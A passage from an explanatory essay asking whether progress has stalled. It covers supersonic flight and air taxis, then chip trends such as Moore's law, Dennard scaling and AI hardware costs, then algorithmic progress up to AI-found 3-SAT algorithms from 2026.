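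New York Airways tried a version of the flying car with professional pilots. It ran scheduled helicopters between Manhattan and the airports, for some years from the roof of the Pan Am Building. In 1977 a helicopter's landing gear collapsed on the roof, and the rotor killed four people there and a pedestrian in the street below. The airline closed two years later.

### Hall's dissent

J. Storrs Hall, an American nanotechnology researcher, disagrees with most of this. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, first published in 2018, he argues that flying cars were technically within reach and that society stopped them. He gives two main causes. The first is that growth in energy use per person stopped in the 1970s, after the energy available to civilisation had grown by about 7% a year since the first steam engines. He finds that most of the failed forecasts in mid-century science fiction were for things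 that needed a lot of energy. The second cause is regulation, in which he includes lawsuits against manufacturers.

The history of small aircraft gives the second argument some support. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, the largest, stopped making piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability claims. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna started again, but total output recovered only to about 3,000 a year in the mid-2000s. Liability seems to have been one cause of the collapse, though fuel prices and a large stock of used aircraft probably explain more of it. Liability also cannot explain why the Aerocar, which was certified, failed to find buyers twenty years before the collapse, when energy was cheap and energy use was still growing.

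I think the energy argument is weaker than the correlation suggests. Anything that needs a lot of energy is also expensive to run, so it would tend to fail whether or not national energy use was growing.

Aviation did not run short of fuel either. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the world's airlines, excluding those of the Soviet Union and China, burned about 1.5 million barrels a day around 1980. By 2019 the worldwide figure was about 6 million. Airlines used the extra fuel to carry many more people at the same speed.

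Hall's case is strongest on the 1973 ban, and the FAA now largely agrees with him. The ban limited speed, although the complaint was about noise. A company that found a way to fly supersonically without a boom would still have been breaking the law, so for fifty years nobody had much commercial reason to look for one.

### The revival

In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit. Under *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026), an operator could fly at any speed over land if it showed that the boom's pressure at the surface would stay below 0.11 pounds per square foot. This is much stricter than the 1.5 pounds per square foot that the FAA was willing to allow the American SST in cruise in 1963. A second proposal is to cover noise at take-off and landing. *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency aims to make both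 final by mid-2027.

One way to meet the limit is a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground, so a shock wave bends upwards on its way down. If the aircraft is flying slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second at the surface and 295 at cruising height, so in still air the highest speed that works is about 340/295, or Mach 1.15. Wind and temperature can raise or lower this speed. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with a small test jet, and plans to fly its airliner, the Overture, at Mach 1.1 to 1.3 over land and 1.7 over water. At Mach 1.15, a flight from New York to Los Angeles would save a little over an hour.

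The environmental groups Earthjustice and the Sierra Club think the proposed limit is still too loose, according to the aviation site Avi-Go. They argue that the FAA has not shown that people on the ground would find 0.11 acceptable, and that peak pressure is a poor measure of how loud a boom seems.

NASA is trying to soften the boom at its source. Its X-59, a research aircraft with a very long nose that keeps the shock waves from merging, first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reports. Witnesses reported a quiet thump. NASA plans to fly it over towns and ask residents what they think, repeating the Oklahoma City experiment with a quieter aircraft. The FAA's proposal would not yet allow airliners to use this method if their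 booms exceeded the limit. Bernd Liebhardt of the German Aerospace Center told National Geographic that he doubts the design can control the stronger booms caused by accelerating and turning.

Boom has made test flights, but it has yet to build its airliner, Overture, or a complete engine for it. It fired the engine's core for the first time on 21 November 2026 (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026). The company plans to sell the same core first in generators for AI data centres, with deliveries from mid-2027, and hopes for a first commercial flight in 2030. United Airlines has a conditional deal for 15 Overtures, and its chief executive said in October that the earlier target of 2029 was "not going to happen" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

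Flying cars are coming back as electric air taxis. Electric motors are light and simple enough that designers can spread six or more rotors around the aircraft, which makes it quieter than a helicopter and lets it survive the failure of one. Many designs have wings that carry the weight in cruise, so they need full power for only a minute or two at takeoff and again at landing. The battery is the weak point, because it stores a small fraction of the energy of the same weight of fuel and keeps most trips short. China certified a pilotless two-seater made by EHang in October 2023. The FAA issued rules for training pilots and operating such aircraft in 2024, but at the end of 2025 neither Joby nor Archer, the leading American developers, had a type certificate, the design approval required for regular passenger service. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports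 that the US government is trying to speed up certification. Even if it succeeds, these aircraft will be taxis flown by professionals or computers between fixed landing sites, and a flying car that people keep in their own garage will be about as far off as before.

### A plateau or a long gap?

Whether airliner speed has reached a plateau or is between two bursts depends partly on whether one measures the fastest airliner or the speed at which most passengers fly. The fastest airliner in service is slower now than it was in 2002. If the Overture flies as planned, it will still be slower than Concorde, so the airliner speed record will remain at its 1976 level. Boom plans an all-business-class cabin, so most passengers will continue to fly at the speed of the 707. Their speed has been flat for almost seventy years, and no airliner on order would change that.

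Airliners kept improving in other ways. New ones burn less than half as much fuel per seat as the first jets did, and flying is far safer and cheaper. Engineers kept making the improvements that airlines would pay for, which after 1970 rarely included more speed.

A supersonic revival could still make the plateau temporary, and two of the old obstacles have weakened. The law may change in 2027, and better computers and weather data make Mach cutoff practical. But supersonic airliners still face high drag and competition from cheaper seats on slower aircraft. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that airlines might buy about 400 advanced supersonic airliners between 1990 and 2010 if somebody could build one that was economical and quiet enough, but nobody did.

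## Has progress in computer hardware slowed down?

Airliners went on getting safer and cheaper to run long after they stopped getting faster. Ordinary processors have gone through something similar since about 2004. Their clocks have barely sped up and their energy efficiency improves more slowly than it once did, but the number of transistors on them still grows at nearly the old rate. Chips built for AI show no clear slowdown so far. These are the approximate doubling times:

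| Measure | Before | After | Time of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | 2.1 years | 2.4 years | gradual, perhaps mid-2010s |
| Clock speed | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2004 |
| Speed on one stream of instructions | 1.7 years | 23 years (in 2018) | from about 2003 |
| Energy efficiency of processors | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | about 2000 |
| AI chips, computing per dollar | 2.5 years | 1.7 years (2023–2025) | no clear break |
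| AI chips, computing per joule | 2 to 2.7 years | 2 to 2.7 years | no clear break |

A quantity that doubles every 2.4 years still grows by a third each year, compared with less than 3% for one that doubles every 27 years.

### Transistor counts

The newest evidence on transistors comes from a public database of processors that MIT released on 17 November 2026. According to *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026), it began about five years earlier as a private project. A client at Sony PlayStation paid for the early work to show his engineers recent trends in computing. Koomey later worked with Neil Thompson of MIT, and the database now covers both CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, and GPUs, the graphics processors that now do much of the computation in AI.

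In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plotted the average number of transistors on a CPU for each year from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years. The average falls behind the line, and he concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". Physics World dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* shows similar counts up to 2021 but finds them surprisingly close to Moore's forecast.

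The two views are closer than they sound. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of Wikipedia's list of processors, finds that transistor counts have doubled every 2.12 years since 1970. Over fifty years, that rate gives a chip a little over a third of the transistors that doubling every two years would. The shortfall is large for a chip designer but barely visible on a logarithmic chart that runs from two thousand transistors to two hundred billion.

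It is harder to tell from that list whether the rate itself has changed. Splitting the chips at the median year gives a doubling time of 2.08 years for the earlier half and 2.44 years for the later half, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Processors released in the same year now range from tiny phone chips to enormous server chips, so the later points scatter widely. Koomey's database was compiled more carefully than Wikipedia's list, so its results deserve more weight.

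Transistor counts also overstate recent progress in making transistors smaller. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose at most about 860 square millimetres at once. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, filled nearly all of that area with 80 billion transistors. Its 2024 successor, the B200, has 208 billion, but on two joined pieces of silicon. The count per piece rose by 30% in two years, a rate that would double it about every five years.

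### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that Moore's law depended on this, because a chip that keeps gaining transistors eventually melts unless each transistor gives off less heat.

The power that a transistor uses in switching is:

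P = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance, which is the charge that the transistor and its wiring hold per volt. V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Under Dennard's rules, each new generation made every dimension about 0.7 times as large and cut the voltage in the same proportion. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so the clock could rise by 40%. The table shows what that does to the heat, and what happens if the voltage stays where it is:

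| Change per generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance (C) | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared (V²) | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed (f) | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| **Power per square millimetre** | **× 1** | **× 2** | **× 1.4** |

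As long as the voltage fell with each generation, a chip of the same size got twice as many transistors, all running 40% faster, for the same power. With the voltage fixed, the same increase in transistors and speed doubles the heat. Even if the clock speed also stays fixed, heat per square millimetre rises by 40% a generation, so designers have to keep parts of the chip idle at any moment.

The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, but below the threshold a small current still flows. At room temperature, the best that an ordinary transistor can do is:

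leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold ÷ 60 millivolts)

The 60 millivolts come from the thermal energy of the electrons, so better manufacturing cannot reduce them. Lowering the threshold by 0.2 volts multiplies the leakage by about 2,000. By 2005 leakage already accounted for about a third of the power used by leading processors, so chipmakers could not lower the threshold much further. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so it could not fall much further either. It had dropped from 5 volts around 1990 to about 1.2 in 2005, which by itself cut the energy of each switching event by a factor of 17. In the twenty years since, it has fallen only to about 0.7 volts, whereas at the old rate it would now be below 0.2.

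In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that on current trends chips would produce as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. Intel still tried to raise clock speeds, but in October 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and the next month it began selling a 3.8-gigahertz version. Clock speed had grown about 5,000-fold in the 33 years since the first microprocessor, which ran at up to 740 kilohertz. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, about 60% higher than the Pentium 4 almost twenty years earlier.

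With faster clocks ruled out, manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip. Desktop chips went from one core to two in 2005, and some server chips now have 192. The gain depends on how much of a program can run in parallel. If that share is p, then n cores speed the program up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

According to Amdahl's law, a program that is 90% parallel runs 4.7 times as fast on eight cores as on one. It can never run more than ten times as fast, however many cores it uses, because the other 10% still takes as long as before.

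Progress nearly stopped for a while for the parts of a program that can't run in parallel. According to a 2018 lecture by the processor designers John Hennessy and David Patterson, cited in Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, speed on a single stream of instructions grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but by only 3% a year at the time of the lecture. That was a low point, partly because Intel was then years late with its next manufacturing process. Growth has since recovered somewhat but remains far below 52%.

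### Energy efficiency

Koomey's original estimate for energy efficiency, now known as Koomey's law, was more exactly a doubling every 1.57 years. He and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, later found that after 2000 the doubling time at full load lengthened to about 2.6 years. The gain per decade works out as follows:

- 2^(10/1.57) ≈ 83 times at the old rate
- 2^(10/2.6) ≈ 14 times at the new one

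Over twenty years, the old rate would have given about 6,800 times as many computations per joule, and the new rate gives about 200 times.

We can use the power equation to estimate roughly how large the break should have been. Dividing power by the switching rate gives C × V², the energy of a single switching event. When voltage and capacitance both shrank to 0.7 times their previous values each generation, that energy fell almost threefold. At two years a generation, efficiency doubled every 1.3 years. With voltage fixed, only the fall in capacitance helps, and efficiency doubles about every four years. The observed doubling time of 2.6 years is shorter than that because voltages kept falling slowly and designers reduced waste, for example by shutting off idle parts of the chip.

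### Chips built for AI

AI systems spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. The multiplications hardly depend on one another, so Amdahl's law barely limits the gain from doing them in parallel, and a chip that does almost nothing else can leave out much of the circuitry of a general-purpose processor. That circuitry uses a lot of energy. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that, on chips of a few years earlier, a CPU used about 70 picojoules to fetch and manage one instruction. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers took 0.2. An AI chip reduces the instruction energy per multiplication by using one instruction to start hundreds or thousands of them.

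Google's first chip of this kind, the TPU, ran trained neural networks 29 times as fast as a CPU and with 80 times the energy efficiency, according to Peake's account of the Hennessy and Patterson lecture. At 2.6 years per doubling, ordinary processors would need more than sixteen years to gain a factor of 80, but a chipmaker can remove the general-purpose circuitry only once.

Lower precision has the same drawback. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits in each number doubles a chip's speed. AI developers learned to use less exact arithmetic, going from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. By that rule, those two or three halvings made chips four to eight times faster, but Epoch AI sees little or no room for another halving.

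How much of the progress came from such sources? Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a breakdown in 2023. He said that the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at running AI models had risen a thousandfold in about ten years:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5 |
| Better transistors | 2.5 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |

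Dally picked the most favourable task, and he works for the company that sells the chips. The transistors' small share of the gain is still striking, since they contributed much more in the decades before 2005. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, used a less favourable measure, with precision held at 16 bits, and found slower growth, at 36% a year or about 20-fold in ten years.

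Buyers care more about computation per dollar. An earlier Epoch AI study of GPUs found that operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, and the group's November 2026 overview still gives about 2.5 years for AI chips since the early 2010s. The price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, but the newer chip does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Part of that gain again comes from lower-precision arithmetic. When both chips use 16-bit arithmetic, the gain per dollar is about eight times, based on Nvidia's own speed figures.

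Epoch AI combined prices with sales to estimate how much performance the average dollar bought. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (with a margin of error from 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI measured performance as Gray did in 1999, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement.

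Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. A three-year period covers little more than one such switch, so the 1.7-year figure may partly depend on when the period happens to start and end. Chips sold in 2025 also used more power than their predecessors. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 chip, but draws between four and five times the power.

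Price depends on competition as well as technology. Google's TPU v6e offers more than twice the performance per dollar of the average chip bought at the end of 2025. Google pays its suppliers close to the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Stronger competition could therefore lower the price of computing for a few years without technical progress.

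Energy efficiency has improved a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. The group's 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29% a year. According to the same overview, the B200 does three times as much computation per watt as a chip from 2020, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of whole machines improved by 34% a year, doubling every 2.4 years, almost entirely because of better chips. All these doubling times are close to the 2.6 years that Koomey and Naffziger found for ordinary processors, so even specialised chips have not improved as fast as processors did in the twentieth century.

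Operations per second may understate recent progress. When a chip is used to answer questions with a large AI model, its speed is often limited by how fast data arrives from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index that also counts memory and communication. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

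### What it costs to keep going

Moore's 1965 article was about cost, and by that standard Moore's law may already have failed. Hutcheson (2025), who says he has championed the law for more than forty years, declares it dead in *The Chip Insider* because the cost of processing a given area of silicon now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

Recent prices also suggest that transistors are no longer getting cheaper. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, reportedly charges about $30,000 for a wafer from its newest process, against $20,000 for the one before. The new process fits about 15% more transistors into the same area. If the reports are right, each transistor costs about 30% more. Computing per dollar has still kept rising, because the gains from specialisation and lower precision have outweighed the higher cost of transistors. Once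 those gains run out, computing per dollar will depend much more on what transistors cost.

Chip factories have become more expensive too, though more slowly than Rock's law predicts. The law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. An advanced factory cost about $1.5 billion in the mid-1990s, and at that rate would have cost about $270 billion thirty years later. The actual cost is roughly $20–30 billion, which means it has doubled every seven or eight years. Even so, it has grown faster than the industry's income. One factory cost the equivalent of about 1% of the world's yearly chip sales in 1995 and costs about 3% now. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips of their day around 2002, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do today.

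The number of researchers has risen even more steeply. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s, so the number doubled roughly every ten years.

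This result depends on how research productivity is defined. Bloom and his colleagues count it as constant if the same number of people sustain the same percentage growth. By a less demanding measure, transistors added per chip, a researcher today achieves vastly more than one in 1971. But the question here is whether computing will keep up its percentage growth, so their standard is the right one. The result also shows how progress could slow without reaching any physical limit. If the number of researchers stopped growing and productivity kept falling on the same trend, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four after five more doublings.

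Ordinary buyers have lately seen prices rise instead of fall. AI chips need a fast, expensive type of memory, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make almost all of it. The same companies supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips drove up prices in all those industries in 2025. That December, an executive vice president of Micron called the mismatch between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the business.

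New factories can end a shortage like this, and memory prices have always gone up and down, but slower progress in memory technology has made this one worse. In the 1990s, makers could supply far more memory every year from the same amount of silicon because they kept shrinking the cells. The density of ordinary memory chips has grown slowly since about 2010, so most of the extra supply has to come from new factories, which take years to build.

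### What engineers have planned

Transistors can still shrink, but not by much. Names such as "2 nanometre" are labels for a generation and do not measure any part of the chip. The finest wires on such a chip are about 20 nanometres apart from centre to centre. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most large chipmakers, published a roadmap in 2026 that extends to 2038. In the 2022 edition, Imec expected the wire spacing to shrink from about 21 nanometres to between 16 and 12 by 2036. Even a spacing of 12 nanometres would fit only three times as many wires and transistors into the same area after twelve years, whereas doubling every two years would give 64 times as many.

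Most of the remaining gain in density therefore has to come from building upwards. Current circuits place two types of transistor side by side, and the 2022 roadmap projected that chipmakers would stack one on top of the other from the early 2030s. IBM showed such a prototype in June 2026. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that it holds almost 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized piece of silicon and is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's previous prototype. IBM thinks it could reach the market in as little as five years.

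The new prototype may be a technical breakthrough, as Lee's article presents it, but it does not restore the old pace. IBM's previous prototype, from 2021, was a little over half as dense, so its laboratory has taken five years to nearly double the density.

Memory makers have built much further upwards, and now make flash memory, the kind that stores photos on a phone, with more than 200 layers. This is cheap because they drill through the whole stack and form the cells of many layers at once. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for processors. Each layer of transistors needs most of the expensive steps again, so a second layer saves area but much less money. Heat is also an obstacle, because two layers of transistors produce twice the heat of one, and it has to leave through the same surface. This is a smaller problem for memory because its cells sit idle most of the time, while a processor's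 transistors have to switch to be useful.

### How far away are the limits of physics?

The ultimate physical limits are too distant to affect the next few decades. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd derived the highest speed that quantum mechanics allows for a given amount of energy. A one-kilogram laptop that turned all its mass into energy for computing could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Present technology is about 35 powers of ten short of the limit on speed, according to an article by Volkan Gurses that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer, two IBM physicists who worked out much of this theory, wrote in *Scientific American* (1985) that they could not claim to offer engineers guidance.

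Energy is where the limit is nearest. In 1961 Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, so each operation uses roughly 250 million times Landauer's minimum. But a single operation involves something like a thousand switching steps, so the energy per bit is a few hundred thousand times the minimum. Gurses puts this ratio at less than a million. A millionfold improvement would take twenty doublings, or about 52 years at 2.6 years per doubling.

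Ordinary circuits will probably stop getting more efficient well before they reach Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2 for erasing a bit. A switch that used only that much energy would constantly flip at random, and a reliable one needs about 40 to 100 kT. Most of the energy also goes into charging the wires between transistors. The chip industry's 2015 roadmap projected that the total for an ordinary circuit would level off at about 50,000 kT. If that is right, the remaining gain is at most about 14-fold, or ten years of progress at the current rate. The 50,000 kT figure is an engineering forecast rather than a physical limit, so a better design could beat it.

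MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026), which introduces Gurses's article, argues that physics leaves plenty of room for improvement, even though the easy gains have ended and the industry now relies on ever-bigger data centres. Further improvement of this kind would require a different type of computer. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and Bennett showed that a computer need not erase any. As Works in Progress explains, a machine that adds 3 and 5 normally discards the two numbers once it has 8. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run the calculation backwards after copying out the answer, which would recover most of the energy. However, the circuits save energy only if they switch slowly, so doing the same amount of work in the same time takes more chips.

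Another possibility is to make the computer very cold. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that takes an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip, about a millionth of what today's chips use. It works at −269°C, where Landauer's minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all of that saving to pump out the heat. Real refrigerators need several hundred watts or more for each watt of heat they remove at that temperature, which would reduce the millionfold advantage to a few thousandfold at best.

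## How fast has software improved?

People who use computers and people who study algorithms (the step-by-step methods that programs follow) tend to have opposite impressions of software. In 1995 the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that programs were getting slower more rapidly than computers were getting faster, which is now known as Wirth's law. In 2010 a council of scientists advising President Obama reported that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) points out that the council relied on data about only one kind of algorithm.

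Both impressions can be right, because Wirth meant everyday programs, while the council meant the best known methods for well-defined mathematical problems. A word processor can get slower while the best method for factoring large numbers gets faster.

Wirth thought that fast hardware hid the waste, and that customers could not tell essential features from ones that were just nice to have. Taken literally, his law would mean that computers respond more slowly every year, and for some tasks they do. In 2017 the programmer Dan Luu used a high-speed camera to measure how long computers took to show a typed letter on the screen. An Apple IIe from 1983 took 30 milliseconds, while many much newer machines took more than 100. Part of that delay comes from keyboards and screens, and the newer machines draw millions of pixels where the Apple drew a few hundred characters. But processors had become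 thousands of times faster in the meantime, and letters on those machines still appeared no sooner. Most heavier tasks did speed up, so the law is an exaggeration.

### How much speed ordinary programs waste

Charles Leiserson of MIT and colleagues measured the waste in one small program in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020). The program multiplied two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns. They rewrote it six times and ran every version on the same 18-core computer:

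| Version | Running time | Gain over the version before |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11 times |
| C | 9 minutes | 4.4 times |
| C, using all the cores | 70 seconds | 7.8 times |
| Tables split into small blocks | 3.8 seconds | 18 times |
| Compiler set to use vector instructions | 1.1 seconds | 3.5 times |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 2.7 times |

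Python is easy to write but slow, because the computer interprets each instruction again every time it runs, and this program performs 69 billion multiplications. A compiler translates C into the processor's own instructions before the program starts. The largest gain came from splitting the tables into blocks. A processor has a small amount of very fast memory next to its cores, and it can use a block that fits there many times before fetching more numbers from the slower main memory. Vector instructions multiply several pairs of numbers at once.

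The last version was about 62,000 times as fast as the first. That is sixteen doublings, or 32 years of Moore's law. But every version does the same 69 billion multiplications, so the whole gain came from using the machine better, and a programmer can make this gain only once. The last version ran at about 40% of the computer's theoretical peak, so using the machine better could speed it up by at most another factor of 2.5.

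Few people who multiply large tables ever wasted that much, either. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a similar, smaller test in which a simple Python program took more than two minutes and a call to a standard library took 40 milliseconds. Experts had tuned the library long before. Most of the remaining waste is in programs that nobody has had a good reason to tune, since an expert's time often costs more than a faster computer. Leiserson and colleagues expected slower progress in chips to make such tuning worthwhile more often, but they expected the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

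### The best known methods

Evidence on the best methods is better, though the results depend heavily on the problems chosen. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared the contributions of software and hardware in logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades, and about half of that seemed to come from faster machines. Successive versions of some planning programs doubled in speed every year when run on the same modern hardware.

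Grace warns that figures like the last one probably overstate progress, because people tend to report on the problems that improved most. Results for satisfiability (SAT) problems show how large this bias can be. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to find out whether any combination of values meets all of them. João Marques-Silva, who helped develop modern SAT programs, published examples to illustrate how quickly they had improved. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001. Improvement in the regular SAT competitions was much slower. Grace found 189 problems that the organisers had used in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, and the best time to solve them fell by an average of 35% in two years. At that rate, speed doubles about every three years.

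Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid this bias by taking their problems from textbooks. They found 113 families of algorithms in 57 textbooks, with each family consisting of all the methods for one problem. They counted a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

One example is the problem of finding the consecutive stretch of a list that has the highest total. The first published method, in 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. For a million numbers, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need 32 years. Within two years, better methods had cut the steps to n² (17 minutes) and then to roughly n log n (a fiftieth of a second). In 1982 another method needed only n steps, which takes a thousandth of a second. No method can make the number of steps grow more slowly than n, because a program has to read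 every number at least once.

Few families improved that much. Just under half barely improved at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone found a way around steps that grew exponentially. The rest lay in between. How they compare with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

| Size of the problem (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
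|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

For a typical textbook problem, better hardware contributed more than better algorithms, unless the problem was very large. Algorithmic progress also slowed. Computer scientists improved 34% of the algorithm families then known in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms had already reached the theoretical optimum, and others may have become harder to improve.

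Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps, whereas Grace had found fairly smooth progress from year to year. The results differ mainly because Grace measured working programs, which also benefit from many small adjustments that Sherry and Thompson do not count. Even so, almost all the progress in chess software between 2006 and 2013 seems to have come in one jump.

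### The 3-SAT result

The most famous recent jump concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Better methods cut this to about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems. For 100 variables, that means about 400 billion steps instead of 10^30, but the number still grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. If they are right, researchers might bring the 1.307 closer to 1, but they could not get it below some limit greater than 1.

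The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about this many steps, for some constant c:

steps = 2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. For large enough problems, the algorithm is therefore faster than 1.307^n, 1.001^n and every other exponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October without human input, after writing about 14 million tokens (word fragments). Both companies also produced computer-checkable versions of their proofs.

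The main consequence is for theory, because computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that the known methods for many other problems were close to the best possible. For example, the obvious way to find k people who all know one another in a network of n people takes about n^k steps, and under the hypothesis nobody could do much better. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such conclusions may still be true but have lost their support. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every hard problem. Finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, for instance, can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem, but the rewriting adds so many variables that the algorithm gives no speedup.

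The algorithm will not speed up any practical program. The fraction in the exponent shrinks so slowly that, even if c were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the formula would give fewer steps than 1.307^n only for problems with more than about 10^168 variables. The actual threshold is far higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions on them). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

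Practical SAT programs use a different idea, conflict-driven clause learning. When a program reaches a contradiction, it finds which earlier choices caused the conflict and adds a condition that rules out that combination from then on. Problems from industry have a lot of structure, so one such condition can eliminate a huge number of combinations. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. The method improved sharply in practice in 1996 with GRASP, a program that Marques-Silva co-wrote. In his own later comparison, GRASP took four seconds to solve a problem that a 1994 program had failed to solve in half an hour. But GRASP did not improve the worst case, which is what the Exponential Time Hypothesis is about.

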